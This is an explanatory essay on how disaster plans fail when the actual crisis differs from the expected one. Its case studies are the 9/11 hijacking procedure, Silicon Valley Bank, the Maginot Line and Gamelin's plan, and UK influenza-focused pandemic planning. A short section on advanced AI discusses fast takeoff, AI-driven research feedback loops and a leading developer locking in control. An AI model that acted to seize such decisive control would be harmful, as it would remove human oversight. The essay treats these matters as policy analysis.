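# Preparing for the wrong scenario: how catastrophe plans fail when the crisis differs from the one expected, and what this means for AI

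## What it means to prepare for the wrong scenario

Governments, armies and companies usually write each disaster plan with one particular disaster in mind. On 11 September 2001, the United States had a plan for hijacked airliners in which the pilot would report the hijacking by radio or transponder code, officials would pass the news up two chains of command, and a fighter would follow the airliner from five miles behind and watch where it went. That morning the hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the four aircraft and used the aircraft as missiles. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, judged the procedure "unsuited in every respect" to what happened. The military got at most nine minutes' warning for any of the four aircraft, and it got that much because controllers in Boston bypassed the procedure and contacted the air defenders directly.

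A scenario describes a course of events that planners write a plan for, without predicting that it will happen. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls its own scenarios plausible descriptions of how the future may develop, "neither predictions nor forecasts". Health officials who plan for an influenza pandemic need not believe that influenza will come next. But when stockpiles, training and exercises all follow a single scenario, a country ends up in much the same position as if it had bet on a prediction.

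An assumption is a claim about the future that a plan depends on. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. The method counts an assumption as important if its failure would force large changes in the plan. Dewar called these assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book of the same name. The hijacking procedure had three load-bearing assumptions, which all failed within the same hour: the aircraft would stay easy to identify, there would be time to go up the chain of command, and the hijackers would not want to die.

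Scenario mismatch is the gap between the crisis planners prepared for and the one that occurs. Some gap is certain, because no crisis unfolds exactly as expected. The gap matters when it breaks something the plan depends on.

### How a crisis can differ from the plan

The differences fall under six heads, and one crisis can show several of them.

- Cause: British officials had long planned for an influenza pandemic and a coronavirus came, so that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", in the words of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024).
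- Route: American air-defence exercises before 2001 had the hostile aircraft arrive from abroad, and the hijackers took theirs over inside the United States.
- Scale: engineers designed the Fukushima nuclear plant for tsunami waves of 5.7 metres and waves of over 14 metres hit it in 2011, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose findings the Irish news site The Journal reported.
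- Speed: in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank lost more deposits in a day than the Federal Reserve's liquidity rule anticipated in a month, as a chart published by the Hoover Institution shows.
- Who is involved: cockpit doors that could resist intruders also kept out everyone who tried to stop a Germanwings co-pilot from flying into the Alps in 2015, according to the French investigators' report, BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*.
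- Which institutions it hits: deposit insurance protected ordinary savers at banks, and in 2007–2008 the run (many creditors withdrawing short-term funding at once, each for fear that the others will) struck firms that lived on loans from other firms.

These categories overlap, so it is easy to put a mismatch in the wrong one. The run on Silicon Valley Bank stood out because of the bank's customers, although it looks like a plain case of speed. Many were young technology firms that shared the same venture-capital backers, took the same advice to withdraw and messaged one another while they did it. The bank lost 25 per cent of its deposits in one day, and another 62 per cent were due to leave the next. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that smartphones explain this speed. It estimates that newer technology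 saves depositors some hours or perhaps a day or two. Corporate customers were already moving their money by computer in 1984, when Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, lost 30 per cent of its funding in ten days.

So the withdrawals were fast largely because of who the depositors were, and the right fix depends on the cause. If technology caused the speed, regulators should assume faster outflows of uninsured deposits at every bank. If the makeup of the depositors caused it, supervisors need to find out how similar each bank's customers are.

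Parts of a plan can still be useful when the crisis differs from the one expected. At 9:42 on 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney, the Federal Aviation Administration's national operations manager, learned that an aircraft had struck the Pentagon and ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given that order before, but controllers guided about 4,500 aircraft down without incident because they could land aircraft safely in any scenario.

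### Why planners reach for the last crisis

Part of the explanation is psychological. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on the use of fictional scenarios in AI and security policy, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) blame availability bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely after living through one like it. Anchoring can make this worse when planners work from a single scenario, because they base all later estimates of its likelihood or damage on their first one and never go back to check it.

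The last crisis also provides data. A regulator who has to set a figure in a rule for how fast money can leave a bank can measure past runs, but has no data on a kind of run that has never happened.

Institutions can also prepare for the wrong scenario. The United States and Canada set up NORAD, their joint air-defence command, in 1958 to counter the Soviet Union. Its formal mission did not distinguish between threats from inside and outside the continent, but the 9/11 Commission found that it had come to define its job as defending against attacks from outside. After the Cold War the number of bases with fighters on alert fell from 26 to seven, and some in the Pentagon wanted none. Air-defence officers responded with a list of new dangers, including terrorists, and NORAD held exercises in which terrorists used aircraft as weapons. But the planners still had the aircraft come from abroad,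 which left time to identify them and send up fighters, and they worried mostly about weapons of mass destruction on board. Dewar describes how the assumptions behind a plan that once worked become part of an organisation's routines and culture, until nobody can challenge them because everybody shares them.

The public pushes in the same direction. After a disaster, the bereaved, the press and the legislature want a promise that it will never recur, and the most visible way for a government to keep that promise is to prepare for the same disaster again. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wrote that the state's failure "cannot be allowed to happen again". The Inquiry rightly asked for an assessment of a wider range of risks, though it is harder to win public support for that than for a stockpile against the last virus.

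The proverb for this habit, that generals always fight the last war, has no single author. O'Toole (2026), in *Proverb Origin*, traces it in print to November 1919, when Robert Blatchford wrote that the ordinary statesman or military man "always prepares for the last war". Generals became the usual target only around 1930, in a remark that a newspaper or magazine of the day credited to the novelist Ford Madox Ford. The proverb is commonly attributed to the French prime minister Georges Clemenceau, but that attribution first appears in O'Toole's chronology in 1938, nine years after his death. Winston Churchill used a version in 1948 but called it a joke that people told in Britain about the War Office, as JL points out in *Generals are always fighting the last war*, a posting to a mailing list on American English. People soon applied the proverb to other fields too. The examples Popik collected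 in *Generals always fight the last war* include a 1941 complaint that the banking system only ever sets up protection against past experiences, and several jokes from the 1940s about economists and the last depression.

The proverb about generals fighting the last war is only half right as advice. American Heritage's *Fighting The Last War, and the Next One* argues that where military technology is stable, as it was through the long age of black powder and sail, the lessons of the last war probably still hold, and commanders like Napoleon who upset them are rare. Planners who reject the past can also go wrong by preparing for an unlikely war. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who noted that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Plans for such an attack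 put missiles on hair-trigger alert, which raised the danger of accidental war.

### Wrong scenario, poor preparation or bad luck

People tend to call any failed plan a plan for the wrong scenario. Often something else went wrong.

The hijacking procedure is a clear example of preparing for the wrong scenario. Even if everyone had followed it perfectly, the best possible result would have been a fighter five miles behind American Airlines Flight 11 as it hit the North Tower. A useful test for other cases is whether the plan, if fully funded and perfectly carried out, would have worked against the crisis that occurred.

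Silicon Valley Bank failed mostly because it prepared badly for the right scenario. A run is about the oldest scenario in banking, and Barr, who oversaw the Federal Reserve's response, calls this one a textbook case of mismanaged interest-rate and liquidity risk in *Managing Financial Crises* (2025). The bank had failed its own internal stress tests for a run. Its managers then changed the assumptions behind the risk measurements, which lowered the measured risk but left much of the real risk in place. On the morning of the run, the bank had pledged a little over $5 billion in collateral for emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, but it had more than $150 billion in uninsured deposits. A run this fast would have strained a well-managed bank too.

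The two failures can occur together, as they did in Britain in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found the country ill prepared for any pandemic, "let alone the coronavirus pandemic that actually struck". Officials had never properly tested the government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, and then neither applied nor adapted it. Better influenza planning would have closed only part of that gap.

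A planner can also judge the odds correctly, spend accordingly, and still lose. Someone who books an outdoor table when the chance of rain is 10 per cent has planned well, but will get wet one time in ten. To tell this from a bad plan, one has to know what the planner knew and what covering the other outcome would have cost, as well as the outcome. For a losing plan to count as a good bet, the planner must also have taken the risk knowingly. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed a booming economy without anyone there noticing the assumption. The head of planning was taken aback when Dewar's team pointed it out, and the market turned down before the company had fully thought through what it would do.

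Rounding a small chance down to zero is a worse mistake when the possible damage is catastrophic. Suppose an attack has a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a precaution that reliably prevents the attack for $20 million a year is cheap. If planners round the chance down to zero, the same precaution looks like a waste of money. Montgomery and Nelson think this kind of rounding explains why the FBI and the aviation authorities did not act on warnings before 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. The plot struck officials as highly unlikely, and it may well have been, but that did not justify ignoring it.

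### Planning for advanced AI

Planners for advanced AI have no previous crisis of the same kind to base their plans on, and they disagree about what the first one would look like. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their engineers train a model with enormous amounts of data and computing power rather than writing in its abilities by hand, and they learn much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. A developer's lead is how far ahead it is of the next one, usually measured in months. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the copies after release.

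Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how long it would take, with guesses ranging from days to decades. They also disagree about whether progress would be smooth or sudden, and whether one developer would be far ahead or several would be close together.

People who expect a short and decisive takeoff usually argue from a feedback loop in which AI can do AI research, so each better system can speed up the development of the next. If AI doubled the pace of research and the resulting systems doubled it again, four years of progress at the old rate would fit into one. A lead of a few months could then grow into a very large gap in ability. Decisions about what goals the systems have, who controls them and whether rivals cooperate would have to be made in that short period, and whoever came out ahead might be able to make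 those decisions last. Sceptics answer that research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that can't be rushed, and that the slowest of these limits the overall pace. The two sides disagree about how far better ideas can substitute for more hardware and time.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, lists several features of the future that determine which policies make sense, including the course of takeoff, the time left before transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make such systems safe. Planners also need a threat model, an account of who or what causes the harm, by what route and on what scale. One study the group reviews, by Kilian and colleagues, sets out 14 such features with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 distinct scenarios. Kilian and colleagues reduced these to four by surveying experts and grouping their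 forecasts, so the four scenarios are only about as reliable as those forecasts.

Forecasts about AI have been poor. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, the site's predictions only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis cited by Convergence Analysis. In a later tournament, forecasters with strong track records and AI specialists argued for months about the risk of human extinction from AI. They had incentives to persuade each other but still disagreed widely at the end.

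Some of the things a government or company would need take longer to build than a short takeoff might last, so they may not be able to wait until they know what form takeoff will take. Britain had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could scale up quickly when Covid-19 arrived. Federal Reserve staff worked through the night with Silicon Valley Bank to find more collateral, but by morning the bank could not be saved. Laws, trained inspectors and secure data centres also take a long time to produce. If takeoff is fast, the evidence showing its form will arrive when little time is left to use it, so planners have to commit to some assumptions early and accept that a few will be wrong.

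Planners who stick to sober scenarios can still prepare for the wrong one. In 2020, Montgomery and Nelson advised planners to rewrite the future as little as possible and to avoid scenarios that relied on machine-learning methods or datasets that did not yet exist. Anyone who followed that rule would have excluded much of what frontier models could do by 2026.

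## Working out what went wrong: the Maginot Line

The Maginot Line, the belt of forts that France built mainly along its German border in the 1930s, is the usual example of a country preparing for the wrong war. In the popular account, the French expected a repeat of 1914–18, spent their money on forts and waited behind them, and in May 1940 the Germans went round the end of the line. Within six weeks France asked for an armistice. People now use the name for any defence that gives false comfort. The historian Becker reaches the same verdict in the encyclopedia entry *Maginot Line*, calling the line "a vain enterprise" and arguing that the money should have gone on tanks and aircraft.

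The Germans went around the forts, as the French had intended, and the French sent their best troops into Belgium to meet them. The French lost the campaign because of a mistaken belief in another part of their plan, which planners will miss if they blame the forts.

### What the line was for

French planners between the wars had to plan around a shortage of men. So few children were born in France during the First World War that by 1940 it had only 4.3 million men aged 20 to 34, while Germany had 8.3 million even within its 1937 borders. These figures come from *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940* (Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe, 1985), a RAND study for the Pentagon of how four countries planned for the war. French voters also disliked long conscription, and from 1927–28 men served for only one year. Most of the army was therefore made up of reservists living at home, and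 it could not fight until they reported for duty.

This left France open to a sudden attack by Germany's small professional army before mobilisation was complete. The forts were meant to hold off such an attack while the reservists assembled. They would also let France guard the German border with fewer men, freeing the mobile units for use elsewhere. And they would block the easiest route into France, forcing a German invasion to come through Belgium. An attack there would almost certainly bring Britain into the war, and France could fight it alongside the Belgian army and away from French soil. Behind a stable front, the Allies would build up their strength for about two years and then attack.

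French generals argued through the 1920s over whether to build a continuous front, like the trenches of the First World War, or separate fortified regions, which would need fewer troops and could also serve as bases for an offensive. The supporters of fortified regions won, according to *La ligne Maginot*, a guide from the Musée du Génie, the French army engineers' museum.

The main line ran from Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg, to Lauterbourg on the Rhine. According to Passmore's *What Was The Maginot Line?* (2025), laws of January 1930 and July 1934 paid for 19 large artillery forts and 32 smaller infantry forts, with gun positions and shelters between them. Along the Rhine, the army relied on the river and machine-gun posts. The 1930 law also covered forts on the Italian border, and the 1934 law added a few key points to the north, including La Ferté. This was the last fort at the north-western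 end, and it had 106 men and no artillery.

The Ardennes, the wooded hills of southern Belgium and Luxembourg, lay beyond La Ferté, followed by the long Belgian border to the sea. France built little there, partly because the Belgians would have taken forts on that border as a sign that France meant to abandon them. The public often heard otherwise. In 1934 *More Forts*, in New Zealand's Evening Star, reported that new French orders would complete a chain of defences from the Channel to Switzerland, although the underground works it described were only for the stretch between Margut and Arrancy.

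Parliament voted 2.9 billion francs for the Maginot Line in January 1930, and by 1940 the cost had doubled, according to EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built*. The historian Karine Varley, reviewing Kevin Passmore's *The Maginot Line* in *History Today*, puts the total at around six billion francs, or roughly seven billion euros today.

### May 1940

When war began in September 1939, General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, had to decide where to meet the Germans in Belgium. Shuster (2023) describes three versions of his plan in *Trying Not to Lose It*. In September he proposed an advance to the river Escaut, in western Belgium. In November he moved the line 65 to 95 kilometres further east, to the river Dyle. In March 1940 he added the Breda variant, which would send the French Seventh Army into the southern Netherlands to join the Dutch. The result is known as the Dyle–Breda plan.

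Gamelin wanted to keep the fighting away from France's northern factories and German aircraft off the coast facing England. Above all, he hoped that advancing would add 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions to his side. A division was a formation of some 10,000 to 20,000 men, and armies of the time measured their strength in divisions. On paper this worked, since by May the Allies had 151 divisions against Germany's 135.

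Gamelin's plan to help the Dutch committed the Seventh Army, which included seven of the 22 divisions France had in reserve in the north-east. Another five were set aside in case the Germans came through Switzerland, which left ten for everything else. General Alphonse Georges, who had to carry out the plan, objected that it sent his reserves to the far north when the main German attack might come in the centre. Gamelin answered that abandoning the Dutch was out of the question.

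Germany invaded Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands on 10 May, and the Allied columns moved forward as planned. The Seventh Army reached the Breda area and the British the Dyle, while the French First Army took up positions south of the British. In central Belgium the Allies fought what they took to be the main German force, and for a time they held off its tanks. Meanwhile, most of the German armour was driving through the Ardennes, about 240 kilometres south of Breda.

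On 13 May German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Dinant in Belgium and at Monthermé and Sedan in France. Armoured divisions followed and turned west towards the Channel, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. About 338,000 troops escaped by sea from Dunkirk. The Germans then broke through the remaining French front on the Somme and the Aisne and came round behind the Maginot Line.

Gamelin's plan was for the wrong scenario, because it would have failed even if executed perfectly. The French carried out the advance almost exactly as he had written it, and the better they did so, the more troops the Germans could trap. Germany's generals had at first intended to attack where Gamelin expected, but Hitler found that too predictable and took up General Erich von Manstein's proposal to strike through the Ardennes instead. Jacobsen and colleagues think French planning might have scored "a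 great triumph" if the Germans had kept to their earlier plan.

### The belief about the Ardennes

The French plan depended on a belief about how long an attacking army would need to get through the Ardennes. Many accounts say instead that the French thought the forest impassable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, for example, explains the low priority of that sector by the forest's reputation as "impenetrable". French planners did doubt that a modern army could fight its way through, but their belief about time was more specific and easier to defend.

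A French war plan of 1929 allowed for a German attack through the Ardennes and across the Meuse. The planners expected it only after an attack through Belgium had stalled, and with eight or nine days' warning, because the Germans would first have to move their artillery and supplies. Gamelin's staff still used that estimate in 1940, so the defences at Sedan were meant only to delay an attacker until reinforcements arrived.

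The plan depended on this assumption, which depended on several others. French officers expected the Belgians to block the forest roads by felling trees and blowing up bridges. The Belgians did little of this, because the Ardennes mattered much less to their own defence and Belgium's neutrality had ended detailed talks between the two staffs. The French also believed that nobody could cross a defended river without massed artillery, which takes a long time to bring up. At Sedan and Dinant the Germans massed aircraft as well as tanks.

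Even if the estimate of eight or nine days had been right, the French would have needed troops to send when the warning came, and they had far fewer once the Seventh Army had left for Breda. The troops covering the Ardennes included the weakest class of reserve division, whose men were 36 years old on average, often had only a year's training and were the last to get anti-tank guns. The Germans crossed the Meuse on the fourth day of the invasion.

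### The warnings

Signs of an attack through the Ardennes had been building since the previous autumn. In November 1939 Allied intelligence counted 20 to 25 German divisions opposite Belgium and Luxembourg. By January there were 57, while the number opposite the southern Netherlands had risen only slightly. Aerial photographs showed eight new bridges over the middle Rhine, and the Germans were laying pontoon bridges on the rivers along the Luxembourg border. In March 1940 Pierre Taittinger, who sat on parliament's army committee, toured the Sedan sector and was shocked at how poorly defended it was, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*.

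In *Le desastre de Mai 1940*, a letter republished by an association of French intelligence veterans, Marty (2021) recalls working at headquarters in late April 1940 on an order to study a German invasion of Belgium and the Netherlands with its main effort at Sedan. Marty, from the intelligence bureau, concluded that several armoured divisions could reach the Meuse within 48 hours and attack immediately. The study then went to an artillery officer in the operations bureau, who added that the Germans would need several weeks to bring up enough guns. Marty says he barely managed to get the words "subject to technical surprise" into the report. He wrote the letter years later to support the intelligence services in a dispute over who was to blame, so his account needs some caution. But the artillery officer's reasoning matches what is known of French planning since 1929.

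Other stories have weaker support. The military-history blogger coolbert (2013) quotes an account in which the French attaché in Bern predicted on 30 April that the Germans would attack at Sedan between 8 and 10 May. A claim of such an exact warning would need better evidence than a blog.

Gamelin found an explanation for each sign that his plan was wrong. He took the activity on the Rhine for preparations to attack the French troops who had advanced towards Saarbrücken, so he pulled those troops back. He knew that the Germans usually kept their tanks 100 to 150 kilometres behind the front, so he thought the tanks opposite Luxembourg were waiting to go into Belgium. The growing German numbers made him want the Belgian and Dutch divisions even more, which gave him a reason to press on with the plan.

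Gamelin also had good reasons to doubt any single report. All winter the Germans had prepared offensives and put them off, causing repeated false alarms among the Allies. Some of the Allies' best information came from opponents of Hitler inside the German army, and it accurately described the earlier plan to attack through Belgium. On 10 May the Germans did invade Belgium and the Netherlands, as Gamelin expected, and for the first few days he seemed to be right.

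His staff might have done better if they had agreed beforehand on a signpost, an event that would show the assumption was failing. Bridges appearing on the Luxembourg border would have been a natural choice. Without a signpost, they judged each report separately, and no single report was strong enough to overturn a plan that had taken months to prepare.

### What historians blame

Critics have long said that the Maginot Line dulled French thinking. Supporters of Charles de Gaulle spread the idea of a defeatist "Maginot mentality" after the war. Vinen recounts in *Bunker Mentality* that Pierre Mendès France, a politician who had joined the Free French, illustrated the mood with a story about well-meaning Parisian ladies who raised money to plant roses along the line. More serious evidence comes from March 1935, when the war minister, General Louis Maurin, asked parliament how anyone could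 imagine France attacking after it had spent billions on a fortified barrier.

Passmore rejects the idea of a Maginot mentality. French officers argued about doctrine for years, many disliked fortification, and Gamelin's advance into Belgium owed much to their impatience with a purely defensive war. The advance is the best evidence for his view, since an army that had stayed on its own border could not have been encircled in Belgium. Maurin's speech helps explain why France did so little for Czechoslovakia and Poland, but not why the best French troops were in the wrong place in May 1940.

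Passmore still finds some fault with the line. During the war nearly half of France's two million front-line soldiers were serving on it at any one time, and all the best divisions served there in turn. The fort crews needed only about 45,000 men, according to the engineers' museum. The rest were there because the design relied on ordinary troops to hold the ground between the forts, and because the line had so little heavy and anti-aircraft artillery that the generals added men to compensate. Passmore concludes that the line's weight in the French military system hampered the operation in Belgium. Jacobsen and colleagues also fault the high command for never planning how to move these troops sideways once the direction of the German attack became clear.

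The line served most of its purposes fairly well and one badly. It protected mobilisation in September 1939, and it kept the Germans off the direct routes into France until the campaign was lost. None of the large forts fell to the enemy, according to the French history magazine Pôle Jean Moulin, though in mid-June six German divisions broke through a weaker stretch between Saint-Avold and Puttelange. The line was also supposed to save men, but in practice it tied down a great many of them.

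Shuster, who teaches at the US Naval War College, blames Allied planning and thinks the campaign was lost before it began. Gamelin prepared for the German attack that seemed most likely, which was also the one he would have made himself, and had no plan for the one that could do the most harm. His three plans differed only in how far the Allies would advance. Shuster adds that the planners could have found a warning in the war of 1870, when the Germans won a decisive victory over France at Sedan.

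Jacobsen and colleagues asked why French war plans took the form they did, and found that threat assessment counted for rather little. Budgets, alliances and the number of available soldiers decided what the generals could plan for. As military service got shorter, the plans shrank from an offensive into Germany in the early 1920s to pure defence by the end of the decade. France gave up offensive plans before construction of the main line began and before Hitler came to power. The French did overestimate the German army, crediting it in 1935 with twice its real strength. This made their governments more timid in a crisis, but it did not determine the basic design.

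This finding makes Shuster's explanation incomplete but does not refute it. France was short of soldiers, and the promise of 32 extra divisions helps to explain why Gamelin kept the Breda variant when his own generals doubted it. But the French budget did not force him to send his mobile reserve to the Netherlands, which Jacobsen and colleagues themselves call the greatest planning failure of the campaign. For the same reason, Becker's wish for more tanks and aircraft is only a partial answer. Allied forces were already roughly equal to Germany's except in the air, and Gamelin would probably have sent any extra tanks to Belgium with the others.

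In the 1980s NATO was considering whether to fortify the West German border. Jacobsen and colleagues thought the popular lesson of the Maginot Line had done much to turn people against the idea by making them fear a "Maginot mentality". They acknowledged other sound objections, such as the cost, but thought this one rested on a misreading of history.

### Questions to ask about a past failure

A planner who wants to learn from a case like this should first establish what the safeguard was meant to do. The best evidence is what its designers wrote before the disaster, because afterwards people judge it by what turned out to be necessary. The French staff wanted the line to protect the army while it mobilised and to let fewer men hold the German border. Newspapers gave the impression that the staff had promised a wall to the sea.

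The next step is to check, separately for each purpose, whether the safeguard did what it was meant to do. If it mostly worked and the disaster happened anyway, a belief elsewhere in the plan must have been wrong. One way to find that belief is to imagine the safeguard stronger or weaker and see whether the outcome changes. Twice as many forts on the German border would not have stopped Gamelin from sending the Seventh Army to Breda. Strong forts at Sedan might have given France the days it needed, but the high command thought it already had those days, so it saw no need for the forts.

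The same questions apply to the cockpit doors in the Germanwings crash. The doors worked as designed, but the belief that danger would always come from the cabin was wrong. Weaker doors might have saved that flight, but they would have made hijacking easier again. Keeping two people in the cockpit at all times addresses the mistaken belief without weakening the doors.

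## Choosing the scenarios: influenza plans and Covid-19

Gamelin planned for the German attack that seemed most likely. British officials did much the same with pandemics in the years before 2020, and their choice is unusually well documented because the public inquiry into Covid-19 could demand documents and sworn evidence. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett 2024), the first report by the inquiry's chair, traces that choice through the government's risk assessments, its pandemic strategy and the exercises that could have exposed the mistake.

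### How the UK assessed its risks

The UK government produced its first National Risk Assessment in 2005 and its first National Security Risk Assessment in 2010, and combined them in 2019. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, ran the process, and the health department designed the scenarios for infectious disease. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely copied the results. When Scottish officials produced their own assessment in 2018, they mostly replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones.

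Officials could not describe every possible emergency, so they sorted risks into groups and wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario" to represent each group. The scenario had to be severe but plausible, and typical enough that anyone who prepared for it would be ready for the other risks in the group. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years.

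The assessors asked people to read each case as a scenario, not a prediction, which was hard to do when there was only one scenario. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the mild "swine flu" pandemic of 2009–10, had already recorded unease that people would mistake the reasonable worst case for a forecast.

There were two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease, one for an influenza pandemic and one for an outbreak of any other new infection. The figures below come from the assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. "Casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

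| Year | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Other new infection: deaths | Other new infection: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019, then, officials planned for 4,100 times as many deaths from influenza as from any other new infection. The death toll from Covid-19 fell between the two figures. By the end of 2023 the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving the disease, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. That is over a thousand times the figure for a new infection and less than a third of the influenza figure. The Covid-19 and influenza figures are not comparable, however, because officials assumed nobody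 would do anything to slow influenza, whereas the Covid-19 deaths happened in spite of lockdowns and vaccines.

### A new infection modelled on SARS

The small numbers for a new infection came from a single outbreak of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002–2003 and killed 774 of them. SARS was far deadlier than Covid-19 for those who caught it, but much easier to stop. Few people carried it without symptoms, so health workers could find the sick, trace their contacts and isolate both groups. Countries with large outbreaks contained SARS this way without a vaccine, rapid test or effective treatment.

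In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised the health department that another new infection was likely, but said it could not yet estimate anything more about how likely or how damaging it would be. The department estimated the damage anyway, using figures from SARS alone. Hallett calls this a significant error. It implied to everyone who used the assessment that a disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

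SARS was a good example of a new infection, but the department was wrong to let one outbreak set the upper limit for a whole class of diseases when its own advisers had declined to name a limit. From then on, officials had to plan on the assumption that a very large outbreak would be influenza and that a coronavirus outbreak would be small.

Officials' assumptions about the response made this worse. In the 2019 scenario for a new infection, they expected basic contact tracing to bring the outbreak under control. In the influenza scenario, they left out countermeasures on the grounds that nobody could predict how well these would work against an unknown virus. Each assumption is defensible, but together they meant that contact tracing appeared only in the scenario with 2,000 casualties, so nobody had to work out what tracing would require if millions were infected.

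The facilities Britain built matched the scenario. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, NHS England set up a programme for rare and very dangerous infections, which officials called high consequence infectious diseases. The programme achieved its aims. For airborne diseases it commissioned four treatment centres with two beds each, or eight beds for all of England. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, the agency then responsible for controlling outbreaks, said it regarded a few hundred cases of these diseases as "large scale".

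Even the plan for a small outbreak may not have existed. From 2008 to 2019, ministers were assured in successive risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, but the government never produced it. The only documents found were an interim SARS plan from 2003 and an internal Public Health England plan from 2014 for a related disease.

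### Planning to cope with the deaths

The UK had one strategy for a pandemic, the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, which the health department published in November 2011. All four UK governments adopted it. Its planning figures came from a short calculation. Half the population would fall ill, and 2.5 per cent of those would die if there was no effective treatment. With the 2020 population of about 67 million:

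- 67,000,000 × 0.5 = 33,500,000 people ill
- 33,500,000 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The 820,000 influenza deaths in the risk assessments come from the same calculation, as 2.5 per cent of 32.8 million. Between 1 and 4 per cent of the sick would also need hospital care, or 335,000 to 1.34 million people on the 2020 population. The strategy's stated aim was to be able to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks.

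The 2011 Strategy treated figures like these as something to prepare for, rather than as what would happen if nobody acted to prevent it. It said that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, either where it started or when it reached Britain, and it expected local measures against the spread to have little effect nationally. The government would advise sick people to stay at home and everyone to wash their hands, and would encourage people who were well to carry on as normal for as long as possible.

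Epidemiologists distinguish two ways of doing more than this. Mitigation slows an epidemic so that hospitals face a lower peak, although roughly as many people catch the disease in the end. Suppression reduces transmission enough to make the epidemic shrink. The strategy described the effect of mitigation as uncertain and did not mention suppression.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" did more harm than planning for influenza rather than a coronavirus. He had held the job for 18 months before the pandemic without changing the strategy, so he had reason to blame something he had inherited. But Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary before him, agreed that planners had wrongly ruled out stopping the disease. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed. He accepted that officials had given too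 little thought to stopping a pandemic, but he still wanted a practical plan for when everything else fails.

The two mistakes are hard to separate, because planning for influenza helped to produce the aim of coping with a pandemic rather than containing it. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves little time to find and isolate contacts, so a planner who considers only influenza will tend to give up on containment early. Planning for a slower virus as well would have made it harder to assume that every pandemic must run its course. But officials who had planned for a coronavirus instead and still aimed only to cope would have ended up with much the same hospitals and mortuaries, and no additional contact tracing. Hancock is therefore probably right that the aim mattered more.

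Because nobody planned to stop a pandemic, nobody built what stopping one would need. Hallett found these gaps at the start of 2020:

- Testing: Public Health England knew by January 2017 that a pandemic might overwhelm its laboratories, but Selbie said that it had taken no steps to expand them quickly. It planned to test for surveillance and research, and never to test the population at large.
- Contact tracing: local teams could follow up the contacts of a few patients. None of the four UK nations had a system that it could scale up.
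- Isolation: ministers and officials had not discussed quarantining large numbers of people in a pandemic.
- Borders: in November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme that included emergency plans and quarantine facilities at ports. It had not finished the work when the virus arrived.

Lockdown was also missing from the plans. Professor Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that officials devised it in real time, with no guidelines on when to impose one and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that neither the Treasury nor, as far as he knew, any other Western finance ministry had planned for a whole population staying at home for months. Economic output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. Because the risk assessments did not consider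 measures to stop a disease, they did not consider the side effects of such measures either, and ministers had to weigh them for the first time during the emergency.

### Cygnus and Alice

Exercises can reveal such gaps, and Britain ran two important ones in 2016. The larger, Exercise Cygnus, took place over three days in October and had more than 950 participants from government departments, the health service, prisons and local emergency planning. The organisers imagined an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. They set the exercise in the pandemic's seventh week, so participants did not practise stopping the virus in its early stages.

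Cygnus still showed that Britain was not prepared even for the influenza pandemic it had planned for. Its organisers concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and mortuaries could not take on enough extra work, and hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into a care system that was not ready for them.

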